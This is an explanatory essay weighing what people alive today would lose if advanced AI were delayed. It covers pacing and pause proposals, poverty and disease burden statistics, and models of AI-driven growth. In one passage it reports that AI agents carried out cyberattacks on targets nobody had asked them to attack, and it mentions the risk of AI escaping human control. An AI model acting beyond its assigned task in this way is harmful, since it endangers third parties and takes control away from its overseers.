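# What people alive today would lose in living standards and quality of life if advanced AI were delayed

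## What is given up when AI is delayed, and by whom?

Advanced AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work, or do it better than people. A system that far outperforms people at every intellectual task is usually called superintelligence. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders expect it to greatly speed up medical progress and economic growth. Many of the same leaders think it could cause a disaster through engineered diseases, cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control. That worry has led to a series of proposals for AI delay, meaning any policy or choice that makes more capable AI arrive later than it otherwise would. A delay can last a few weeks or be permanent.

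If the hopes for advanced AI are even partly right, delaying it would harm people who are already alive. With a two-year delay, a family that would have climbed out of poverty in 2033 would stay poor until 2035, and a woman with chronic back pain would wait two more years for a treatment that works. These losses are easy to leave out of an argument about human extinction.

### Barnett's case against waiting

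In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2026) argues for speed because he expects AI to bring the billions of people alive today faster medical progress, far more prosperity and a much wider variety of products. He argues that delay would prolong avoidable suffering among these people, and he thinks the usual argument for accepting that suffering depends on counting people who do not exist yet.

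In his essay *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the future could hold more than 10^23 human lives if humanity survives and spreads through space. Faster technology might save a few billion people at best, while extinction would prevent all those future lives. He concludes that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is better than almost any gain in speed.

Barnett answers that nobody can predict effects on that scale. Most people would reject a ruinous war whose benefits would arrive over the next billion years, and experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years. He also argues that an AI takeover would differ from an asteroid strike that left a dead planet, because AI systems that had killed everyone would presumably go on to build their own civilisation. The loss, though terrible, would therefore fall on the eight billion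 people now living. The same people stand to gain from AI, and he argues that any AI powerful enough to kill them all would also be powerful enough to cure ageing or create material abundance.

For Barnett, whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and how much it reduces the risk of extinction. He would gladly accept a year's delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and doubts that waiting would reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong.

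The point about forecasting also weakens his own case. No technology has yet done what he expects of advanced AI, so the promised prosperity is also a forecast with little track record, even if it covers years rather than aeons.

Barnett's picture of the opposition is also too narrow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a mortal danger, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and points to industries such as nuclear power, where societies take stringent precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Someone who cares only about people alive today can still want a delay on these grounds, since extinction would kill all of them. Barnett and MIRI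 mainly disagree about how large the risk is and how much of it a delay would remove.

Philosophers who take a person-affecting view judge a choice by what it does to particular people, here those already alive. Taken strictly, the view excludes even a child born next year. Excluding future people matters little for a short delay but a good deal for one of thirty years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models the best launch date on this view. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom would not argue that the view is correct, only that it may form part of a more plausible one. Whether withholding a benefit counts as harming someone matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't change how much a person in pain loses from the delay.

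### Living better and living longer

Barnett refuses to trade a ten-year delay for one percentage point because of the deaths he expects in that time. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die from diseases and age-related decline that AI might have cured. Living better is a separate gain from living longer, and people often get one without the other. A cure for migraine, for example, may improve thousands of days of a person's life without extending it. The analysis below covers only how well people live, meaning their income and their freedom from pain and illness. Deaths during a delay would be an additional loss. Because the analysis leaves them out, Barnett's trade-offs between years of delay and percentage points can't simply be applied to it.

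The standard measure of poverty is the World Bank's international poverty line, which the Bank set in June 2025 at $3.00 per person per day, in 2021 prices. Anyone living on less than what $3.00 would buy in the United States at those prices is in extreme poverty. Because food, rent and haircuts tend to cost less in poor countries, the Bank converts currencies by comparing the prices of similar goods in each country. If a basket that costs $10 in the United States cost 200 rupees in India, the Bank would count 20 rupees as one dollar, whatever the exchange rate.

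Health economists often measure health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Each state of health gets a weight, with 0 for death and 1 for full health, usually based on surveys of what people would give up to be well. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal seven QALYs, and a drug that raises the weight to 0.8 for those ten years adds one more without extending life.

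Years lived with disability (YLDs) measure the time people spend with a condition, multiplied by its severity. Ten years with a condition of severity 0.3 make three YLDs. Because YLDs exclude death, they fit a question about how well people live better than QALYs, which also rise when people live longer.

### From a fortnight to forever

The mildest proposals are for pacing, which means slowing the improvement of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) without stopping development. The most prominent advocate of pacing is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access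 to every frontier company, limits on the rate of unchecked progress across companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that even "an extra year or two", well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei does not doubt the benefits. In his September essay, he says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up growth and create a world of abundance, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added poverty reduction to these benefits and rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. One of his five proposed principles for legislation would make companies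 wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a markedly better model to improve later ones.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that such a waiting period would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. For anyone waiting on AI's benefits, the estimates are reassuring because the delay would be weeks or months.

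Amodei has a financial interest in AI development. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued his stake at about $14 billion at the last private share price and about $28 billion if the company lists at $2 trillion, in line with Wall Street estimates. The co-founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the listing documents that the company will take no pacing measures on its own beyond hosting evaluators. None of this makes Amodei wrong about medicine or poverty, but he has reasons to talk up the benefits and oppose a halt whatever he believes. Mowshowitz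 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI can turn out well, so evidence for the benefits has to come from other sources.

Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. They think it will take many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead over China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes their preferred version, Plan A, in which a deal between the two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One proponent told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the slowdown would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

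Living standards would keep rising during a delay. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Kokotajlo, 2026) discusses a scenario, Plan A, in which the economy eventually doubles roughly every year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans hold jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports people who have lost theirs. In that case, a ten-year delay to superintelligence could delay prosperity by much less. But the scenario is Rodriguez and Kokotajlo's own, and they give anything like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

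MIRI's proposed treaty, drafted by Scher and colleagues, is stricter. It would ban training an AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat fewer than many near-frontier models of 2025 needed, and require approval for training runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI. The halt could last decades, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would mean giving up beneficial capabilities.

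Even these advocates of a halt do not ask for a permanent ban. Their halt would end once developers could proceed safely, and the 2025 statement against superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for a prohibition only until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. If such conditions were never met, though, the ban would be permanent in practice. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies too. That comparison fits an indefinite halt much better than a two-year delay.

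Governments could also delay only general-purpose AI. Developers could then still build narrow AI, meaning tools for one kind of task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A commenter on Barnett's essay suggested something similar. Someone, apparently Barnett, replied that general-purpose agents that could replace human workers would do far more for health, because medicine needs manufacturing and delivery as well as discovery. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, since the scanners also required an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale.

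### The area between two curves

Plot a person's living conditions year by year, once with faster AI and once without it, and call the curves F(t) and S(t). What the person loses is the area between the curves over the rest of their life, from today (0) to the end (T):

loss = ∫₀ᵀ [F(t) − S(t)] dt

The height of each curve can represent income or health, with health measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The gap between the curves at any date is the counterfactual gain, which is the benefit with faster AI minus the benefit that would have come by then anyway. A promise that AI could cure most major diseases describes a gross benefit, which is the difference between life after the cure and life today.

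In an example with invented numbers, a woman has a painful condition of severity 0.4 and will live until the end of 2060. Faster AI would bring a complete cure at the start of 2031. Whether or not AI is delayed, ordinary research will produce a drug at the start of 2032 that halves the severity. The gross benefit of the AI cure is thirty years at 0.4, or 12 years lived with disability (YLDs). If the cure comes two years late, she spends 2031 at severity 0.4 and 2032, with the ordinary drug, at 0.2. The delay adds 0.6 YLDs, a twentieth of the gross benefit.

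| Kind of delay | Cure arrives | Loss in YLDs |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing, two years | 2033 | 0.6 |
| Narrow AI only, which finds the cure three years late | 2034 | 0.8 |
| Long pause, ten years | 2041 | 2.2 |
| Permanent ban | Never | 6.2 |

Even the permanent ban costs her about half the gross benefit, because the ordinary drug does the rest.

A cure is a single step up, and incomes can go on climbing. Suppose a delay of D years holds living conditions at today's level F(0) for that time and then lets them follow the faster path, D years late. The loss comes to

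loss = ∫ F(t) dt over the last D years of life − D × F(0)

If AI is delayed by D years, a person alive today gets D more years of present-day conditions and loses the last D years they would have lived with advanced AI. The higher living standards would eventually rise, the more the person loses for each year of delay. If incomes doubled every year, someone two years behind would have a quarter of the income they would have had without the delay, for as long as the doubling continued. How much this reduces their well-being depends on how much extra income improves it.

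The time a person has left also matters. Suppose the woman were older and would die at the end of 2032. The cure would then have a gross value of 0.8 YLDs to her, and a two-year delay would take away the same 0.6 as before. That is now three-quarters of the cure's gross value to her, and a permanent ban would not increase her loss.

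## How much poverty and illness would remain without faster AI?

How much people would lose from a delay depends partly on how living conditions would change if AI improved slowly or not at all. Most of Asia would probably keep getting richer. But the poorest tenth of humanity has gained almost nothing in the past decade, and medicine has made little progress against chronic pain and mental illness.

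### Who is poor now

According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day. The Bank also sets two higher poverty lines for middle-income countries, where many people above $3.00 a day still count as poor by national standards. According to its *Measuring Poverty*, almost one in five people worldwide live below $4.20 a day, and nearly half live below $8.30.

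| Daily line, 2021 prices | Countries it suits | People below it |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | Low-income | 811 million |
| $4.20 | Lower-middle-income | Almost one in five |
| $8.30 | Upper-middle-income | 3.7 billion |

*Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*, by three World Bank economists, calculates that the lowest poverty line allows a family of six what about $675 a month would buy in the United States at 2026 prices. That has to cover food, housing, clothes, school and medicine for all six.

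The research site Our World in Data reported in October that 43 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa are in extreme poverty, compared with fewer than 2 percent in South Asia. In its September update, the World Bank (2026) found only one region besides sub-Saharan Africa with a rate above 5 percent. That region combines the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and extreme poverty there is rising. More than half of the world's extremely poor people live in nine countries.

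In 1990, 2.3 billion people, or 43 percent of humanity, lived in extreme poverty. China had a billion people in extreme poverty that year and almost none by 2015, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, and India's decline began about a decade after China's. Neither country can repeat that success, and most people who are still extremely poor live in places that have had no comparable boom. The global rate has barely moved since 2019. If it had kept falling as it did between 2000 and 2013, 243 million fewer people would be poor today.

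People in extreme poverty live on an average of $1.95 a day, up from $1.80 in 1990, while the world average rose from $13 to $22, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Part of that contrast arises because anyone who passes $3.00 a day leaves the group, so its average must stay below that. The income of the poorest 10 percent of the world's people has no such limit, but the World Bank found that it grew by only 0.1 percent a year over the last decade.

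The United Nations Development Programme measures poverty by what people lack, such as food, schooling, clean water and electricity. It found 1.2 billion people in acute poverty, 51.5 million more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). Population growth contributed to the increase, though 33 countries reduced their poverty rates.

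### How the 2025 revision changed the count

Before the revision, the World Bank set its extreme poverty line at $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. The new line and new data added 125 million people to its count of the extremely poor in 2022 and raised that year's global rate from 9.0 to 10.5 percent, although nobody had become poorer (World Bank, 2025).

The count of people in extreme poverty rose because the World Bank raised its poverty line by more than prices had risen. The Bank bases that line on the national poverty lines of the poorest countries, and many of those had gone up. Better household surveys partly offset the increase by showing that people in many poor countries consumed more than earlier surveys had recorded. The Bank also raised its other two lines, from $3.65 to $4.20 and from $6.85 to $8.30.

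Smaller revisions happen regularly. In September 2026 the World Bank lowered its estimate of extreme poverty in 2024 by 22.5 million people, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation. By the Bank's figures, the number of people in extreme poverty fell by only about 13 million between 2024 and 2026. A drop of ten or twenty million, whether from AI or anything else, would be hard to distinguish from a change in measurement.

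### The outlook to 2030 and 2050

Forecasts of how many people will live in extreme poverty in 2030 differ slightly. Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025) used World Bank projections in which the number falls from 831 million in 2025 to 793 million in 2030, then starts to rise. The Bank's 2026 report projects a higher number in 2030 than today. Up to 2030, the projections in the 2025 article use growth forecasts that the Bank and the International Monetary Fund published that year, while those in the 2026 report assume that each country grows as it did between 2010 and 2019.

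Recent news supports the gloomier outlook. Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, reported that the World Bank expected the world economy to grow by 2.5 percent in 2026, the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly twenty years.

Forecasts for 2050 differ far more. In *Extreme Poverty*, the World Bank economist Mahler (2026) calculates that if every country stays on its current path, the global rate will rise from about 10 percent to about 15 percent, putting more than 600 million additional people in extreme poverty. If every country instead matched South Korea's historical pace, which few have come close to doing, the rate would fall to 1.2 percent. At the typical historical pace, the dozens of countries with extreme poverty above 40 percent would need at least three generations to reduce it to 3 percent.

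*Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050* (2023), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, was more optimistic. It concluded that the world could eradicate extreme poverty by 2050. The paper estimated how income has depended on earlier income, population structure, climate and education across countries, and used those relationships to forecast each country's future income. In such a model, a country with more schooling and fewer dependants tends to get richer even if it has been stagnant until now. Mahler's calculation does not include this effect. The 2023 paper also used the older, lower poverty line. *Two Futures for Global Development* (Kenny and Gehan, 2024) later set out a bad scenario alongside the good one.

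So far, the stagnant economies have mostly stayed stagnant. In 2019 Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, wrote that rapid progress against poverty would end because the poorest economies were not growing, and that progress has since ended. This is some reason to prefer the pessimistic forecasts for the next ten years. Nobody can be confident about the next thirty, because countries have started growing after long stagnation before.

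The 600 million also include many people who have not been born. In countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, population is growing by nearly 2.5 percent a year, which would make their populations about 80 percent larger by 2050. For people alive today, a more useful measure is how long each of them will wait to reach $3.00 a day. Someone on $1.95 a day gets there in 11 years if their income grows by 4 percent a year, and in 22 years if it grows by 2 percent. At the 0.1 percent a year that the poorest tenth has averaged, it takes more than 400 years.

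The outlook is better for people who are already a little above the poverty line. Our World in Data expects growth to end most of Asia's extreme poverty, and the number of people worldwide living on less than $5 or $10 a day to keep falling. In forecasts that don't include an AI boom, India's income per person more than triples between 2020 and 2050, while Nigeria's nearly doubles. A typical Indian family would therefore get a good part of its future prosperity even if AI stopped improving.

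### Countries that are not catching up

Madagascar's income per person is about the same as in 1950, and the country has fallen further behind rich ones. Its average income is below the extreme poverty line, so everyone there would be extremely poor even if income were shared equally. Our World in Data describes similar stagnation in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique, Malawi, Burundi and the Central African Republic, where more than half of the people are extremely poor.

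About half of the world's poor live in eight countries, and Mahler found that only India among them had reduced extreme poverty substantially in the past decade. The rate fell modestly in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania and rose in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan.

Mahler also lists 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 percent by 2050. All but ten of them suffer from armed conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption, and Afghanistan, Haiti, Mozambique, South Sudan, Sudan, Somalia and Yemen suffer from all three.

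People in these countries could lose the most from a delay to AI, because ordinary growth is doing so little for them. But their slow progress without AI doesn't prove that they would progress faster with it, because a war or a corrupt ministry could also block the gains from AI.

Low earnings explain more of this poverty than unemployment does. The World Bank found that the employment rate of adults in poor households is only 6 percentage points lower than that of other adults, but that they earn far less. Getting 75 percent of working-age adults in poor households into work would reduce extreme poverty by a fifth. Raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut poverty by nearly half. The largest gains would have to come from making farms, workshops and small businesses more productive.

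### The price of ending extreme poverty with cash

Rich countries could pay to end most extreme poverty without any new technology. The cheapest possible programme would give each poor person exactly enough to reach the poverty line, and the total of these payments is called the poverty gap. No government could run such a programme, because none knows what each household lives on.

Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, calculated the cost with the information that governments do have. A survey measures living standards in a tiny sample, typically between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000. For everybody else, officials see only characteristics that help to predict living standards, such as the size of a household or the material of its roof. The researchers then look for the payment rule that does most to reduce poverty for a given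 budget:

minimise E[L(Y + t(X))], subject to E[t(X)] ≤ B and t(X) ≥ 0

Here Y is a household's living standard before any payment, X stands for its visible characteristics, and t(X) is the payment to every household with those characteristics. L measures how bad the remaining poverty is, E is the average over the population, and B is the budget per head. The last condition rules out negative payments, so the programme cannot tax anyone. The cost of reaching a target is the smallest budget that achieves it.

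Suppose ten families look identical to an official, but five live on $2 per person a day and five on $4. To lift the first five to $3, the government has to give all ten an extra $1 per person a day. Half the money goes to families that were not poor, and the programme costs twice the poverty gap.

Sahoo and colleagues used surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, and found that cutting extreme poverty from 12 percent to 1 percent would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the corresponding reduction in the poverty gap, about $31 billion. The ratio was 5.4 in an earlier draft that covered 19 countries, so the result does not seem to depend on a few unusual countries. The $170 billion is 19 percent of what a universal basic income would cost.

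Extending the payments to the whole world would cost about 0.3 percent of global GDP, or $318 billion a year according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. That is about $390 a year for each of the 811 million people now in extreme poverty. The worldwide figure is less certain than the one for the 23 countries because it extrapolates to the other half of the world's poor. The payments would also have to continue every year until people earned enough without them, and delivering cash during a civil war would be difficult.

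Karlan, Blumenstock and Youssoufou (2026) want to test the idea at scale, but official aid grants for poverty reduction fell by 8.7 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*. A realistic forecast without faster AI therefore can't assume that the transfers will happen, even though they would cost little relative to the world's income.

### Is $3.00 a day the wrong line?

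The development economist Lant Pritchett thinks that ending extreme poverty is far too low a goal. In a post from *Why “poverty” at low-bar poverty lines can no longer be the goal*, he points out that only about one in twenty Pakistanis was poor under the old $2.15 line. By that measure, a reform that made almost everyone in Pakistan better off would hardly count as helping the global poor, which he finds ridiculous.

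In *Raising the bar*, Pritchett and Viarengo propose an additional poverty line of at least $21.50 a day in 2017 prices, ten times the old one. They looked for the level of consumption at which people reach a barely adequate standard of living by global standards and an extra dollar adds little to well-being. By that line, 99.5 percent of Pakistanis, 97.5 percent of Indonesians and 2.8 percent of Danes are poor. A Danish household at the 10th percentile of its country's income distribution lives on nearly three times as much as an Indonesian household at the 90th percentile of its own.

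According to VoxDev, a website on development economics, Pritchett argues that the higher poverty line weakens the case for cash programmes aimed only at the extremely poor and strengthens the case for productivity growth across whole economies.

The World Bank economists replied that a poverty line should direct attention and aid to those in greatest need. A line of $30 a day, they noted, would draw extra attention to countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, where the largest shares of people have incomes just below it. Roser of Our World in Data also defends the low line, because without it nobody could see whether growth was reaching the very poorest.

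The Bank's economists have the better argument about how to share out a limited aid budget. But a delay to AI would hold back incomes at every level, so a count of the extremely poor leaves out most of the people who would lose. Around 80 percent of humanity lives on less than $30 a day. Someone on $8.30 a day whose income grows by a respectable 3 percent a year will need more than forty years to reach $30, and many people now in middle age will not live that long.

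### Pain, depression and other illness

Illness that disables without killing affects rich and poor countries alike. The main source of figures is the Global Burden of Disease study. Its latest round covers 204 countries and territories and appears in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), by the GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators. In the study's 2017 round, researchers estimated that years lived with disability (YLDs) had risen from 562 million in 1990 to 853 million. The 2017 total equals about a ninth of a year of full health lost per person. In a later round, researchers found that YLDs were rising faster than mortality was falling.

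Back pain, depression and headaches have long been among the largest causes, and anxiety has moved up the ranking towards them. Diabetes, hearing loss and arthritis also rank high. The estimates for the four conditions below come from different rounds of the study.

| Condition | People affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Headache disorders | About 3 billion | Rate almost flat since 1990 |
| Low back pain | 619 million in 2020 | 843 million expected in 2050 |
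| Anxiety disorders | About 360 million in 2021 | Age-adjusted burden up 63 percent, 2010–2023 |
| Depression | About 330 million in 2021 | Age-adjusted burden up 26 percent, 2010–2023 |

The headache figure includes many people with occasional mild headaches, but more than a billion people have migraine. The increases for anxiety and depression have wide margins of error, because many countries have few good surveys of mental health and people may have become more willing to report symptoms. Still, these estimates give no evidence that mental illness is disappearing.

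The number of people with back pain has grown because the population has grown and aged. Among people of the same age, the share with back pain fell by only about a tenth between 1990 and 2020. If ordinary progress continued at that pace for another thirty years, most back pain would remain.

In 2024 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington forecast that global life expectancy would rise from 73.6 years in 2022 to 78.1 in 2050. Healthy life expectancy, which subtracts time in poor health according to its severity, would rise from 64.8 years to 67.4. On this forecast, people would live longer with ordinary medicine but lose more time to poor health, 10.7 years instead of 8.8. But such forecasts largely extend past trends, and a treatment as successful as the recent obesity drugs could make this one too pessimistic.

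## How much could advanced AI speed up economic growth?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. At that pace it doubles every 35 years. Some researchers think advanced AI could make the whole world economy double every two or three years. Others expect a gain so small that it would be hard to detect in economic statistics. People would lose far more from a two-year delay if the first group is right.

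Most of the forecasts are for the United States or the whole world. They project total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), but not how it would be distributed among people.

### Why copying workers could speed up growth

Economists often describe production with a simple equation:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output depends on capital. In the United States, where capital earns about 40 percent of income, α is roughly 0.4. Doubling capital without adding workers would then raise output by only 32 percent, because the same workers can't make full use of twice as much equipment.

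Part of each year's output pays for new capital, and part of the old capital wears out:

yearly change in K = sY − δK

Here s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Extra machines add less and less output, but they all need replacing, so investment alone cannot keep an economy growing. Rich countries keep growing because researchers find new ideas, which raise A. New ideas have become harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

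Advanced AI could speed up economic growth in three steps. First, software and robots would take over work that people do now. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, but a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has the chips to run the copy. Second, AI would do research, so technology would improve faster. Third, people would invest part of the extra output in more chips, robots and power stations, which would produce still more output and research.

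If AI could do every task, labour would drop out of the equation, leaving Y = A × K^α, with a higher α than before. If α is exactly 1, doubling capital doubles output, and the economy grows at a constant rate of sA − δ. If α is below 1, growth eventually slows because something other than labour, such as land or copper, runs short. If α is above 1, growth accelerates.

Growth accelerates more easily if AI systems also do research. In a 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used Bloom's results to estimate that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25 percent. When AI systems do the research, research effort can grow in line with capital, K. Output then rises with K^(α + 0.32), and growth accelerates if α is above 0.68. At an α of 0.6, doubling capital raises output by 89 percent,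 so growth slows. At 0.8, it raises output by 117 percent, so each round of investment funds a proportionally larger one.

### The case for 30 percent a year

Davidson (2021) made the best-known version of the optimistic argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year, which would double its size in under three years.

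Davidson points out that growth of 2 percent a year is recent. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. He attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop: new ideas raised output, higher output supported a larger population, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI could restore the loop, because extra output would pay for more AI systems to do research.

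Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was also plausible, since slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. In a survey he cited, every economist thought there was a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year through 2100, but nobody had shown them the longer history or asked about AI. That history is weak evidence by itself, since the curve that fits it best reaches infinite output in 2047. The case for explosive growth therefore has to depend mostly on the feedback loop.

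*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu see about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. In 2025, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI published GATE, a simulation in which spending on computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

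The Foundation for American Innovation's critique objects that a small change in α can turn explosive growth into ordinary growth, and that economists have no reliable measurements of such numbers for an economy run by AI. It adds that scientific results are not the same as products, and that a millionth AI researcher might contribute very little. These are good reasons to distrust any precise forecast. The critique also argues that people would run out of things they want to buy, which is less convincing when about 80 percent of humanity lives on less than $30 a day. It still predicts a temporary speed-up that could be dramatic, but not sustained growth of 30 percent.

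### Tasks that stay slow

The most important argument against explosive growth is that bottlenecks would limit it. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide what to compute. Jones calls such tasks weak links, because the slowest step limits the whole job.

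Suppose building a house takes 100 hours of work. AI and robots can do 80 hours of that work, and only people can do the other 20.

| Speed of AI on its share | Hours per house | Houses from the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 100 | 1 time |
| 10 times faster | 28 | 3.6 times |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| Infinitely fast | 20 | 5 times |

If AI can do 80 of every 100 hours of work, making it 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster brings only a modest further gain, and no improvement in its speed can raise output more than fivefold. The limit would be twentyfold if AI could do 95 of the hours, and a hundredfold if it could do 99. Automating the last few hours raises the limit far more than automating the first 80. Jones therefore expects growth to accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back total output,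 which delays the large gains.

Even so, a fivefold gain would add more than 8 percentage points a year to growth if it took twenty years to arrive, and a little over 3 if it took fifty. Growth would then fall back to the pace at which the remaining tasks improved.

The example is also strict, because it assumes that nobody can save on the slow tasks by using more of the fast ones. In practice, a builder might choose a design with more machine-made parts and less handwork. Economists measure how easily people can make such substitutions with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the house example. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5, which means that when one task becomes half as expensive relative to another, people use about 40 percent more of it relative to the other. At 0.5, infinitely fast AI on 80 percent of the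 work would raise output 25-fold instead of fivefold. If the elasticity were above one, there would be no limit to the increase in output. Published estimates fall on both sides of one, though most of the work on bottlenecks assumes a value well below it.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure how much bottlenecks matter. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have. Much of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes from the machine's continued improvement at it. A summary of their work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), attributes about half of past American growth to automation.

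Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary widely with their assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites their figures of output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, in which all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The Stanford paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change. But 13 percent is more than six times the historical rate, so growth could be fast even with bottlenecks.

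### Why the lowest estimates are so low

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a much smaller effect in 2024. According to Karger and colleagues, he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it, and roughly corresponds to A in the growth equation. Over ten years, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

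Estimates of this kind add up savings task by task. Korinek and colleagues write the calculation as:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work people actually do with AI × saving on each task

In one example, labour earns 60 percent of income, AI can affect 30 percent of the work, and people use it for 40 percent of that work. AI cuts the cost of each task it is used for by about 36 percent, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 gives a gain of about 3 percent.

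The answer depends almost entirely on the inputs. Acemoglu thought that most tasks within AI's reach were either worth little or too hard for it to do reliably. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used a similar calculation with a much larger gain per task, based on experiments with consultants, analysts and managers. It multiplied 19.9 percent of tasks by an average productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent, which gave a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's. Other estimates fall in between. Karger and colleagues cite two that range from 0.25 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

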